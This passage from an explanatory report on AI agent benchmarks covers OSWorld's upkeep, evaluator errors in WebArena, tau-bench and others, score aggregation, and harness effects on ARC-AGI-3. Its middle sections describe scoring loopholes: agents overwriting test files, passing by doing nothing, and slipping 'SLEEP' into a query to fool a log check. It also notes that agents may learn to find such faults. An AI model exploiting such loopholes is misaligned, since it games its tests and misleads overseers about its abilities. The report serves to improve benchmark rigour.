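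**Redesigned pages.** One task depended on a button at speedtest.net for exporting results as a table. The site removed the button, so agents no longer faced the task its designer wrote. Redesigns also broke evaluators. Some looked for a particular element in a page's code, so they could fail an agent that had reached the right page if the site's developers had rearranged it.

Booking tasks stopped working when their dates passed or the place no longer took reservations. XLANG Lab had to replace one location, Albion Basin, with another.

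Some setup commands ran too early. In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. To move the cursor to the ninth line, the setup program pressed the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. This worked only if the word processor had finished loading and the cursor was on the first line. On a slow machine, the key presses came too soon, and the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place.

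The benchmark's popularity could also make runs fail. XLANG Lab had stored the task files and reference answers on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads whenever too many people fetched them.

Few testers had any reason to report such faults. According to XLANG Lab, people repaired their own copies instead, and in some cases changed tasks to get higher scores. Over time this produced many slightly different versions of OSWorld under the same name, and their scores were no longer comparable.

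### Evaluators that follow the web

In GAIA the reference answer stays the same while the web changes, but in the OSWorld tasks without a stored answer, the reference changes too. One function reads values from the page open in the browser, and another converts relative dates to actual ones. If a task involves finding a flight on the tenth of next month, for example, the evaluator has to work out the date on the day of the run.

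Two agents tested in different months therefore search for different flights, and one month may have more suitable flights than the other. Even within one run, the agent may read a price or a citation count several minutes before the evaluator does, so a correct answer fails if the value changes in between. If a redesign breaks the function that reads the page, every agent fails, even those that completed the task correctly.

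### The repair and the reruns

XLANG Lab mostly changed the evaluators and left the instructions alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible with older ones. Many evaluators now check the address of the final page instead of its code, since addresses tend to survive a redesign. Some accept an approximate match, which makes them less brittle but might pass an agent that ended on a slightly wrong page. Tasks that depend on volatile websites now have a warning flag.

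To reach blocked sites, XLANG Lab added support for proxies, servers that relay traffic from another internet address. Where proxies were not enough, it switched to a similar site, for example from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. It lengthened booking windows from four months to at least eight, which delays the next expiry but does not prevent it. After a command to open a file, the next command now waits until the file is open. The lab also installed missing fonts and moved the task files from Google Drive to Hugging Face.

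The other large change was to run the benchmark on shared infrastructure. At first, testers ran OSWorld's virtual machines on their own computers with VMware, which was slow and made results depend on the computer. In mid-2024, XLANG Lab added a Docker version that runs 8 or 16 virtual machines at once on a good server. The 2025 version runs up to 50 at once on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. This cut the time for a full evaluation from more than ten hours to less than one, and everyone can rent the same type of machine.

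LibreOffice initially took a minute to open on a new AWS machine, because AWS copied each part of the disk image only when a program read it. The team cut the image from 50 to 25 gigabytes, adjusted the disk speed and tuned the pauses between actions for each machine type.

Developers who want a place on the verified leaderboard give XLANG Lab their agent's code, and the maintainers run it. Developers must allow publication of the code that connects the model to OSWorld, but they can keep access to the model private. Institutions that XLANG Lab trusts may submit their own monitoring data and trajectories instead. Central reruns remove most differences in setup between agents, but live websites still change between runs made in different months.

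Testers can still run different sets of OSWorld tasks. Eight tasks use Google Drive and often fail during setup, for instance because the machine's internet address has changed. The benchmark's website lets testers either configure these eight by hand and run all 369 tasks, or leave them out and run 361. An agent that solves 325 of the other 361 scores 90.0% if the tester leaves the eight out, but 88.1% if the tester includes them and they all fail during setup. Xie and colleagues therefore ask testers to state which option they chose.

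### From 12% to 90% on OSWorld

When OSWorld came out, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The later scores below are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the maintainers' official list as of August 7, 2026.

| Date | Agent | Task version | Step limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | best model in the original study | original | 15 | 12.24% |
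| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Verified | 50 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Verified | 150 | 60.8% |
| November 2025 | GBOX Agent | Verified | 15 | 64.2% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts | Verified | 100 | 72.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Verified | 100 | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | 86.0% |

The rise from 12% to 90% combines better agents, repaired tasks and a higher step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But the higher limit cannot explain most of the rise, because GBOX Agent reached 64.2% with the original limit of 15. The effect of the repairs is harder to measure, because that would require running the same agents on the original and repaired versions in the same week.

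The top two entries also worked under different conditions. Claude Fable 5 used only the graphical interface, whereas Intelligence-Indeed Agent could also act by writing code. Each score comes from a single run, so the standard deviation of 0.0 on the list does not measure its stability. H Company's Holo3, one of the few entries with more than one run, averaged 80.4% over two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

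The best agents now score well above humans, but the human score comes from the original study, in which people worked on the unrepaired tasks, including any that were already ambiguous or broken. They might do better on the current version. XLANG Lab's website has pointed visitors to a successor, OSWorld 2.0, since June 2026.

### How much realism to give up

XLANG Lab's repair kept the live websites in the benchmark, so the same problems can return. Designers can prevent this only by controlling the websites, and every way of doing so removes something agents would meet on the real web.

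WebArena's self-hosted websites respond to any route an agent takes, including wrong ones, but they are not the sites people use most. Garg, Caples and colleagues add in *REAL*, a 2025 benchmark, that hosting WebArena requires dedicated machines, that some of its tasks are artificial or ambiguous, and that agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites would not offer.

REAL replaces live websites with imitations of 11 well-known ones, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. Garg and colleagues fixed all prices, availability, messages and dates, and they host the sites themselves, so a tester needs only a browser. The browser stores the agent's changes, and opening a special address clears them. Because the designers control the sites, they can also create situations that a tester can't produce on demand on a real site, such as a slow connection or a ride-hailing search that finds no driver. When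 REAL was released, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of its 112 tasks.

An imitation site contains only what its designers thought to build. Garg and colleagues log the agent in beforehand and leave out CAPTCHAs, so REAL doesn't test how an agent copes with either. Some of REAL's data is AI-generated. Because the sites are publicly hosted, the benchmark also depends on its creators to keep them online and unchanged. Testers avoid that risk if they have their own copies of the containers.

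Capture and replay stays closer to the original site. Software records the site's pages and responses and plays them back later, so an agent sees what a visitor saw at the time, including the original text, clutter and design. But, as with Mind2Web's saved pages, the agent cannot go beyond what someone recorded. The method therefore suits questions whose evidence is on a known set of pages better than shopping or booking tasks, where an agent can reach far more states than anyone can record.

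*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to get past that limit by having AI rebuild a website from the outside. One program explores the site in a browser and records its layout, images, fonts, and what the screen shows before and after each action. It then writes a local site that behaves the same way. A separate program tests the copy but cannot edit it. The first program repairs any differences from the recorded evidence, and returns to the real site if that evidence is insufficient. By October 2026 this had produced copies of 244 websites. For the 84 with cost records, the model calls cost an average of at least $2.63 per site.

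The copies match the originals more closely in appearance than in behavior. Xie, Cai and colleagues compared five of them with versions from WebHarbor, which people had built with the help of coding agents. In a blind comparison of 14 page states, human judges found WebAnything's version closer to the original in 12 cases and equally close in two. In tests of what an agent could do on the sites, however, WebAnything covered 75% of the required capabilities and passed 63.3% of all tests, against 80% and 76.7% for WebHarbor. This weakness is predictable, because a browser visit shows how a site responds to particular actions but not the server program that decides the response. It is serious for an agent benchmark, because a page that looks right but doesn't save a change can make a good agent fail.

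The separate tester also proved necessary. The builder's own checks had passed in 219 of 229 historical pairs of reports, but the independent tests found confirmed discrepancies in 39 of the 229. Anyone who tests on automatically rebuilt sites therefore needs evidence from outside the building process that the tasks still work.

If the task is to find information, a designer can freeze only the sources and leave the websites as they are. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agents on two sets of research tasks, once with live web access and once with stored pages. The stored pages were the benchmarks' official reference sources, which the team downloaded and checked by hand.

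| Tasks | Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four models did better with stored pages, and two gained more than 30 points. The recorded runs point to three problems on the live web: reference pages had disappeared, sites returned empty or garbled content to automated visitors, and tools returned so much advertising and boilerplate that they filled the model's context window. Qwen3 read an average of 127,000 tokens per task on the live web, compared with 17,000 from the stored pages.

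The UniACE paper warns against treating these gaps as a measure of how much harm an unstable web does. The stored collection is smaller and cleaner than the live web, and its designers chose it because it contains the evidence. An agent no longer has to pick the right page out of millions or notice that a source is unreliable, so part of the gain may come from an easier search.

Stored pages are better for comparing two models, because a site can't block one model and not the other. Testing whether an agent can do research on today's web requires live pages, since advertisements, blocked pages and dead links are part of that job. Live scores need to be reported with the test date, and two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents were run at about the same time.

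## How success is scored and how often the scoring is wrong

Even if two agents see the same pages on the same day, their scores are comparable only if the evaluator judges both correctly. Evaluators make two kinds of mistake. In a *false failure*, the agent carried out the instruction but got no credit, and in a *false pass*, it got credit without carrying out the instruction. False failures lower an agent's score and false passes raise it, so a benchmark with many of both can still produce a plausible score.

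### Answers, states and model judges

An evaluator can compare the agent's answer with a reference, inspect the final state, check intermediate states, or use a language model as a judge. WebArena uses all four methods. It scores tasks that end in an answer with three matching functions, and the rest with small programs that inspect the websites.

| Evaluator | Task | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
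| `exact_match` | name the customer with the most cancellations | the answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| `must_include` | find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | the answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| `fuzzy_match` | compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh | GPT-4 judges that the answer means 2h58min on foot and 21 minutes by car |
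| programmatic check | open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user | the browser's address is that of the list filtered by the user's name |

`exact_match` is prone to false failures. For example, it rejects the correct answer "The customer is Samantha Jones" because the wording differs from the reference. GAIA also matches whole answers, but it standardizes the format first. `must_include` accepts any wording around the required text, which makes false passes easier. An agent that listed every customer with every email address would pass the second task. This leniency matters more than the strictness of `exact_match` because WebArena has 176 `must_include` tasks and only 45 `exact_match` tasks, according to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent.

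The travel-time comparison needs a more flexible evaluator. People can write the walking time as "2:58" or "2 hours 58 minutes", and a check that looks only for both times would accept an answer that swapped them. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4 nearly perfect at recognizing equivalent answers. But model judges can be too lenient. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) studies "agreement bias", their tendency to approve the behavior they are shown.

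In WebArena's programmatic checks, a locator fetches the relevant content with a database query, a request to the website or a snippet of JavaScript, and a matching function then looks for keywords in it. For the forum question about needing a car in New York, the locator finds the newest post and extracts its text. The evaluator then checks that the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC", but not whether the rest of the post makes sense.

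These programs can examine any state in the run, which helps when the final state doesn't show what happened. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then restores it may leave the same final state as one that never touched it.

OSWorld scores tasks mainly by their final state. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions, which compare a file, a setting or a page with the expected result, so the agent can take any route to it. However, the designer has to foresee every acceptable end state, and there are usually several ways to do the same job on a desktop.

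*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets three conditions for a sound state check. The reference must include every state that a successful run could reach. The check must cover things that should stay unchanged as well as things that should change. The required change must be complicated enough that an agent can't produce it by chance or by doing something trivial. τ-bench's airline tasks fail this last condition.

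### When doing nothing scores 38%

In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline under a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following a description of the customer and their request that the agent can't see. It reveals these details during the conversation, so the agent has to ask questions, look up records and decide what the policy allows.

The evaluator ignores the conversation's tone and most of its content. It checks only the final database and the required information in the agent's messages, and Yao and colleagues multiply the two results:

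*r* = *r*(database) × *r*(messages)

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct refund with a missing figure scores 0. Yao and colleagues also use the benchmark to measure consistency. The metric, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task.

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, recognize the rule and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found such tasks in 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

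The GPT-4o agent may still have earned points by completing real requests, which the empty agent could never do. It must also have lost points on some impossible tasks by changing something it shouldn't have. Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would therefore also be wrong. A better evaluator would require evidence that the agent had looked up the ticket or explained the refusal.

τ-bench's message check has a similar weakness. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required information is text copied directly from the database. An agent that sends the customer the whole database passes these as well, which brings its airline score to 40%.

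WebArena also contains impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. The reference answer is "N/A", and the model judge accepts an empty reply, so an agent can earn these points by giving up. In the original experiments, GPT-4 got 78% of the impossible tasks right when its prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, but it also gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, its success on impossible tasks fell to 44%, while its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.41%.

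### Checking the failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection for testing automatic evaluators of web agents.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues used the models' shared verdict for the remaining 46.

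They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the evaluator marked the run as a failure. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so the failure was not evidence against the agent. Five more runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
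| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The type of error depends on the type of benchmark. In WebArena, answer matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of the single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. OSWorld's state checks missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. AssistantBench uses the open web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and a failing search engine.

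These samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks. Even WorkArena's 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. For the whole sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, but this doesn't include the reviewers' own uncertainty. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong and one human group marked 20.2%. That set contained the difficult cases by design, so reviewers would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample. Without screenshots, one model detected 8 evaluator errors instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

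The 15.3% is a share of failed runs only. If an agent scores 60% and the same rate holds, about 6 of every 100 verdicts are wrongful failures. But the rate is likely to rise as agents improve. Suppose 5 tasks out of 100 are broken. They account for a tenth of the failures if an agent fails 50 tasks, but half if it fails 10. Evaluator errors that hardly mattered when agents scored 12% can therefore affect the ranking of today's best agents.

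A second audit shows how such errors can distort a comparison. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The agent kept a structured memory and had a limit of 15 or 25 steps, with or without written guidance for the task. Human reviewers then examined every run the evaluator had marked as failed. They changed a verdict only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements.

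| Setup | Step limit | Passes before review | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guidance | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory only | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review raised the four scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because the corrections varied across setups, they also changed the gaps between them. Under the automatic evaluator, the memory-only agent completed six fewer tasks when given ten extra steps. After review, the difference was one task. A developer who trusted the first result might have tried to explain a drop in performance that was mostly a scoring artefact. Common causes of the errors were strict formatting rules, correct changes that the final check missed, and correct results followed by an incompatible final action.

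Both audits looked only at failures, so they could not find false passes, and their corrections could only raise a score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that 6 of its 40 failures were successes. The corrected score is 66%. If 10 of the 60 passes were also false, the true score would be 56%, below the original 60%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the passes have not yet been audited.

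### Looking for false passes

One way to find false passes is to run the evaluator on an agent or answer that shouldn't pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues did this with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they developed from 17 widely used benchmarks and applied to ten. The checklist separates *task validity* (whether an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested) from *outcome validity* (whether a pass means the agent solved the task). Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

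| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | agents can overwrite the test files | up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench (airline) | inaction passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an empty agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | one check looks for a command in a log, not its effect | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
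| WebArena | matching ignores extra text, and the judge accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | website changes broke the evaluators | 28 points too low |

These results don't all measure the same thing. Those for SWE-Lancer and the empty τ-bench agent show what an evaluator would accept, not how much ordinary agents gained from it. The KernelBench figure is closer to real inflation, because it comes from re-examining code that earlier researchers had reported as correct. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken, which could lower an agent's score on those 46 tasks by at most 28 points. An agent that would have failed some of the 13 anyway would lose less.

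CVE-Bench shows how a state check can count a failed attack as a success. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause with the command `SLEEP` and infers hidden information from the delay. The evaluator looked for that command in the database's log, but the log also recorded commands that never ran, so an agent could pass by adding the word anywhere in its query. Fixing this and a second fault, which gave agents an accidental shortcut, reduced the overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points.

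*Veritas* (2026) made the search for such faults more systematic. An AI agent reads an evaluator's code, looks for possible errors, and writes candidate answers designed to expose them. Running the evaluator on those answers shows whether each error is real. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 27 of the 82 evaluators examined accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Of the 158 findings that survived checking, 91 were faults that made an evaluator too lenient and 29 were faults that made one too strict. One evaluator for a genetics task didn't penalize an agent for naming irrelevant genes. Another evaluator gave zero for standard commands in SLURM, a system that schedules jobs on computing clusters.

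The three-to-one ratio suggests that audits of failures have covered the smaller part of the problem, at least in this benchmark. But the ratio is based on faults in the evaluators, and agents may never submit the answers that would trigger them. Agents may find more of these faults as they get more training against automatic scores.

Veritas also tested the software benchmark DeepSWE by removing one block of changes from each reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks, which suggests that the tests didn't check the missing part.

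Veritas submitted the same input more than once to the model judge that scores MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and the verdict changed in 72 of 500 tasks. In 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer after a change of wording. A benchmark with such a judge has no fixed scoring rule, so its environment is not fully reproducible even if every tool and database resets perfectly.

A benchmark's designers can run two simple tests before release. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and a program that follows the reference solution should score close to 100%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend the second test, and the empty τ-bench agent shows why the first is useful. Neither test replaces a review of actual runs, because agents succeed and fail in ways that designers don't expect.

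### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) keeps WebArena's websites but revises its scoring. The team reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty evaluators. These changes reduced false failures by about 11% for one baseline agent.

In the new version, the agent returns a structured answer. For a task about monthly orders, for example, it returns a list of months and counts, along with the type of work it did and a status code. The evaluator converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before comparing them, so it doesn't need a strict text match or a model judge. An agent that can't find something has to give a specific reason, such as missing permission, instead of the general "N/A".

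The evaluator also reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the website. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* toolkit gives the example of an agent that should retrieve some data but only opens the right page. The original WebArena passed this agent because it checked only the page, while the revised version fails it because the agent reports navigation instead of retrieval.

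Since the recorded traffic and the answer contain everything the evaluator needs, a tester can rescore a run months later without starting the websites. If someone finds a fault in an evaluator, they can correct old scores without running the agent again. Each result also includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the evaluator or the task data. This makes the scoring rule much easier to reproduce, although runs saved without the traffic record can't be rescored this way.

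*Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) compared this method with separate evaluators for each task, as in the original WebArena. The separate evaluators wrongly passed some runs in which the agent had made formatting errors or invented information. So the revision seems to remove both wrong passes and wrong failures, and could raise or lower an agent's score.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, lists WebTactix first on the original WebArena with 74.3%, in an entry it checked in October 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 67.3% on WebArena Verified. Feng and colleagues' agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 14.2% on WebArena Verified, or 28.2% with a map of the websites built from recordings of people using them. The systems differ in their models and harnesses as well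 as their evaluators, so these figures can't show which version is harder.

Humans scored 78.24% on the original WebArena, about four points above WebTactix. That gap is smaller than the corrections Gan and colleagues made after reviewing failures. The human score comes from five computer science students who attempted 170 of the tasks, and half of their failures came from misreading the instruction or leaving an answer or action incomplete. Whether the best agents have caught up with people on these tasks depends on how the evaluator treats such cases.

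Even within WebArena Verified, testers don't always run the same tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covered 789 of the 812 because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. "WebArena Verified Hard" has referred to a set of 137 tasks in the original paper and a set of 258 in the documentation.

### From task scores to one number

A benchmark also has to combine its task scores, and the formula can affect which agent comes first. AgentBench's eight environments use different measures. Most use a success rate or a reward, but the lateral thinking puzzles measure how much of the hidden story the agent uncovered, and web browsing measures the share of correct steps. Web shopping scores were so high in 2023 that they would have dominated a plain average.

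Liu and colleagues therefore divided each score by the average that their 27 models had achieved in that environment:

overall score = (1/8) × the sum of (agent's score ÷ 2023 average) over the eight environments

A score of 30.7 in web shopping thus counts as much as 3.5 in the puzzles. GPT-4's overall score works out as follows.

| Environment | 2023 average | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's score ÷ average | 100 ÷ average |
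|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 9.26 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 7.69 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 7.19 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 8.33 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 28.57 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 7.69 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 3.26 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 8.62 |
| Mean of the eight | | | 4.01 | 10.08 |

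GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 means that it did about four times as well as the average 2023 model, with each environment counting equally. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, but 4.01 does not mean that GPT-4 solved 4% or 40% of the tasks.

Liu and colleagues held the averages constant so that later researchers could use the same formula. This keeps old scores valid, but it means the formula still reflects the weaknesses of 2023 models. Those models were especially bad at the puzzles, so each point there is worth almost nine times as much as a point in web shopping. A perfect agent would get 35% of its overall score from the puzzles and 4% from web shopping.

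Suppose one modern agent scores 90 in seven environments and 50 in the puzzles, while another scores 80 in the same seven and 70 in the puzzles. The first has the higher plain average, at 85 against 78.75. AgentBench's formula ranks the second slightly higher, at 7.70 against 7.64, even though that agent scores lower in seven of the eight environments.

The 2025 version of AgentBench leaves out the puzzles and two other environments, so nobody can calculate the original overall score from its results. Recalculating the averages with newer models would reduce the puzzles' influence, but it would change every older score. Comparing the environments one by one avoids the problem but doesn't produce a single ranking.

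OSWorld 2.0, which followed the original OSWorld in June 2026, divides tasks into checkpoints with different weights and combines the results within each task. Dong and colleagues report a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours for its 108 tasks. With tasks this long, pass/fail scoring would give an agent that made one mistake in the last few minutes the same score as one that never started.

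Scoring by checkpoints allows two summary scores. The *full completion rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches every checkpoint. *Average partial credit* is the mean share of available points earned per task. Suppose a task gives 20% for finding some receipts, 30% for entering them correctly, 30% for submitting the claim and 20% for notifying a manager. An agent that does everything except notify the manager gets 80% partial credit but no credit for full completion. If it lost 20% in each of the 108 tasks, its average partial credit would be 80% and its full completion rate would be 0%. An agent that finished 27 tasks and earned no points on the rest would score 25% on both.

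Average partial credit is at least as high as the full completion rate and can be far higher. OSWorld 2.0's launch result was 20.6%. If that is a full completion rate, a later score of 60% or 73% could mean that agents now finish about three times as many tasks. But if the later score is average partial credit, agents may not be finishing any more tasks than before.

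## Why the same environment gives different scores under different harnesses

A benchmark score measures the model and its harness together, so two testers can run the same model on the same tasks, with exact resets and correct scoring, and get very different results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with another, using the same games and reasoning setting.

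### The agent's memory in symbols

Xu's update for the agent's memory can be written in the same kind of symbols as the environment. With *m* for the memory, *u* for the update rule and π for the policy, the agent handles each observation *o*ₜ in two steps:

1. The harness updates the memory: *m*ₜ = *u*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).
2. The agent draws an action *a*ₜ from π(*m*ₜ).

At the end of the run, the evaluator computes the score R from the states and actions. A final answer or a message to a customer counts as an action too.

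The benchmark fixes *s*₀, T, O and R, but neither *m* nor *u*.

Because *m* is not an input to R, agents with completely different memories can earn the same score. If two agents start in the same state of a deterministic environment and take the same actions, they pass through the same states, so R returns the same number. One agent may have understood the task while the other repeated a solution from its training data. Often the actions don't have to match either, as with the two agents that entered the March invoice total.

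A change to *u* can also change the score while the environment stays the same. Imagine four games, each with a different first screen showing a red, blue, green or yellow square. The second screen is identical in all four and has one button of each color. The agent wins by pressing the button that matches the square.

If *u* keeps both screens, any competent model wins all four games. If *u* keeps only the current screen, the prompt at the second screen leaves out the color of the square and is the same in every game, so the model's probability of pressing a given button doesn't change from game to game. The probabilities for the four buttons add up to 1, and each is the chance of winning one game, so the average score is 1/4 however good the model is.

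The agent can get around this limit only if it can store the color somewhere else. On a desktop computer, for example, it could type "red" into a text file before moving on and read the file later. The state *s* would then contain the color even though *m* no longer did. A harness that drops earlier information may therefore lower scores less in an environment with files than in a game.

Memory is only one way a harness affects an agent's actions. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists two other functions of a harness: turning raw feedback into observations, and enforcing permissions and budgets. Two harnesses can differ in any of these while the environment and scoring rule stay the same.

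Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar formal description. They treat the harness as the controller of a feedback loop and the model as a component that retains nothing between calls. In their view, the harness alone determines how fast relevant information drops out of the prompt and how long it takes before the model receives information about an error, so upgrading the model would improve neither.

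That is true for the colored squares, but in other cases the model often does part of the updating. Many harnesses save notes that the model writes or use a model to summarize a long history. A better model can write better notes under the same harness, so *u* depends partly on the model. For example, one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses relies heavily on the model's notes.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

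The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether agents can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games with several levels and no instructions, so an agent has to work out what its moves do and what the goal is by acting. After each action, the agent receives a text version of the screen and the current level number.

The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed that level. People can solve every game, but many take more actions than the baseline or don't finish. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

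The games are deterministic, with no live websites that change and no simulated customers that answer differently. So if a model's score changes with the harness, the difference must come from the harness, randomness in the model's output, or both.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how it worked in July. The model reasons privately about the screen, then replies with an action and an optional short note. The harness keeps the action and the note but discards the reasoning. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation.

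Suppose a model works out on turn 12 that stepping on a blue tile rotates a bridge, but writes only "go right" in its note. On turn 13, it can see the move but not the reason for it, so it has to deduce the rule again. Much later, the harness may delete turn 12. The model can avoid both problems by writing the rule in its notes and repeating it, but it has to guess which of its thoughts will matter later.

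The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, these are *retained reasoning*, which keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available on later turns, and *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. In the notation above, *s*₀, T, O and R are the same for both harnesses, but *u* differs.

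### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra under both

OpenAI looked into the harness because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, although the same model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff read the runs and saw the model spend a long time on each action and make little progress. They reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game from scratch every turn. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the leaderboard.

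OpenAI made both changes before it measured 38.3%, so the figure doesn't separate their effects. The new harness also allowed 175,000 tokens of context instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers this a small difference because the history consists mostly of screen grids, in which each character is about one token.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. These runs used the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the model's developer during a test.

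| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
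| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

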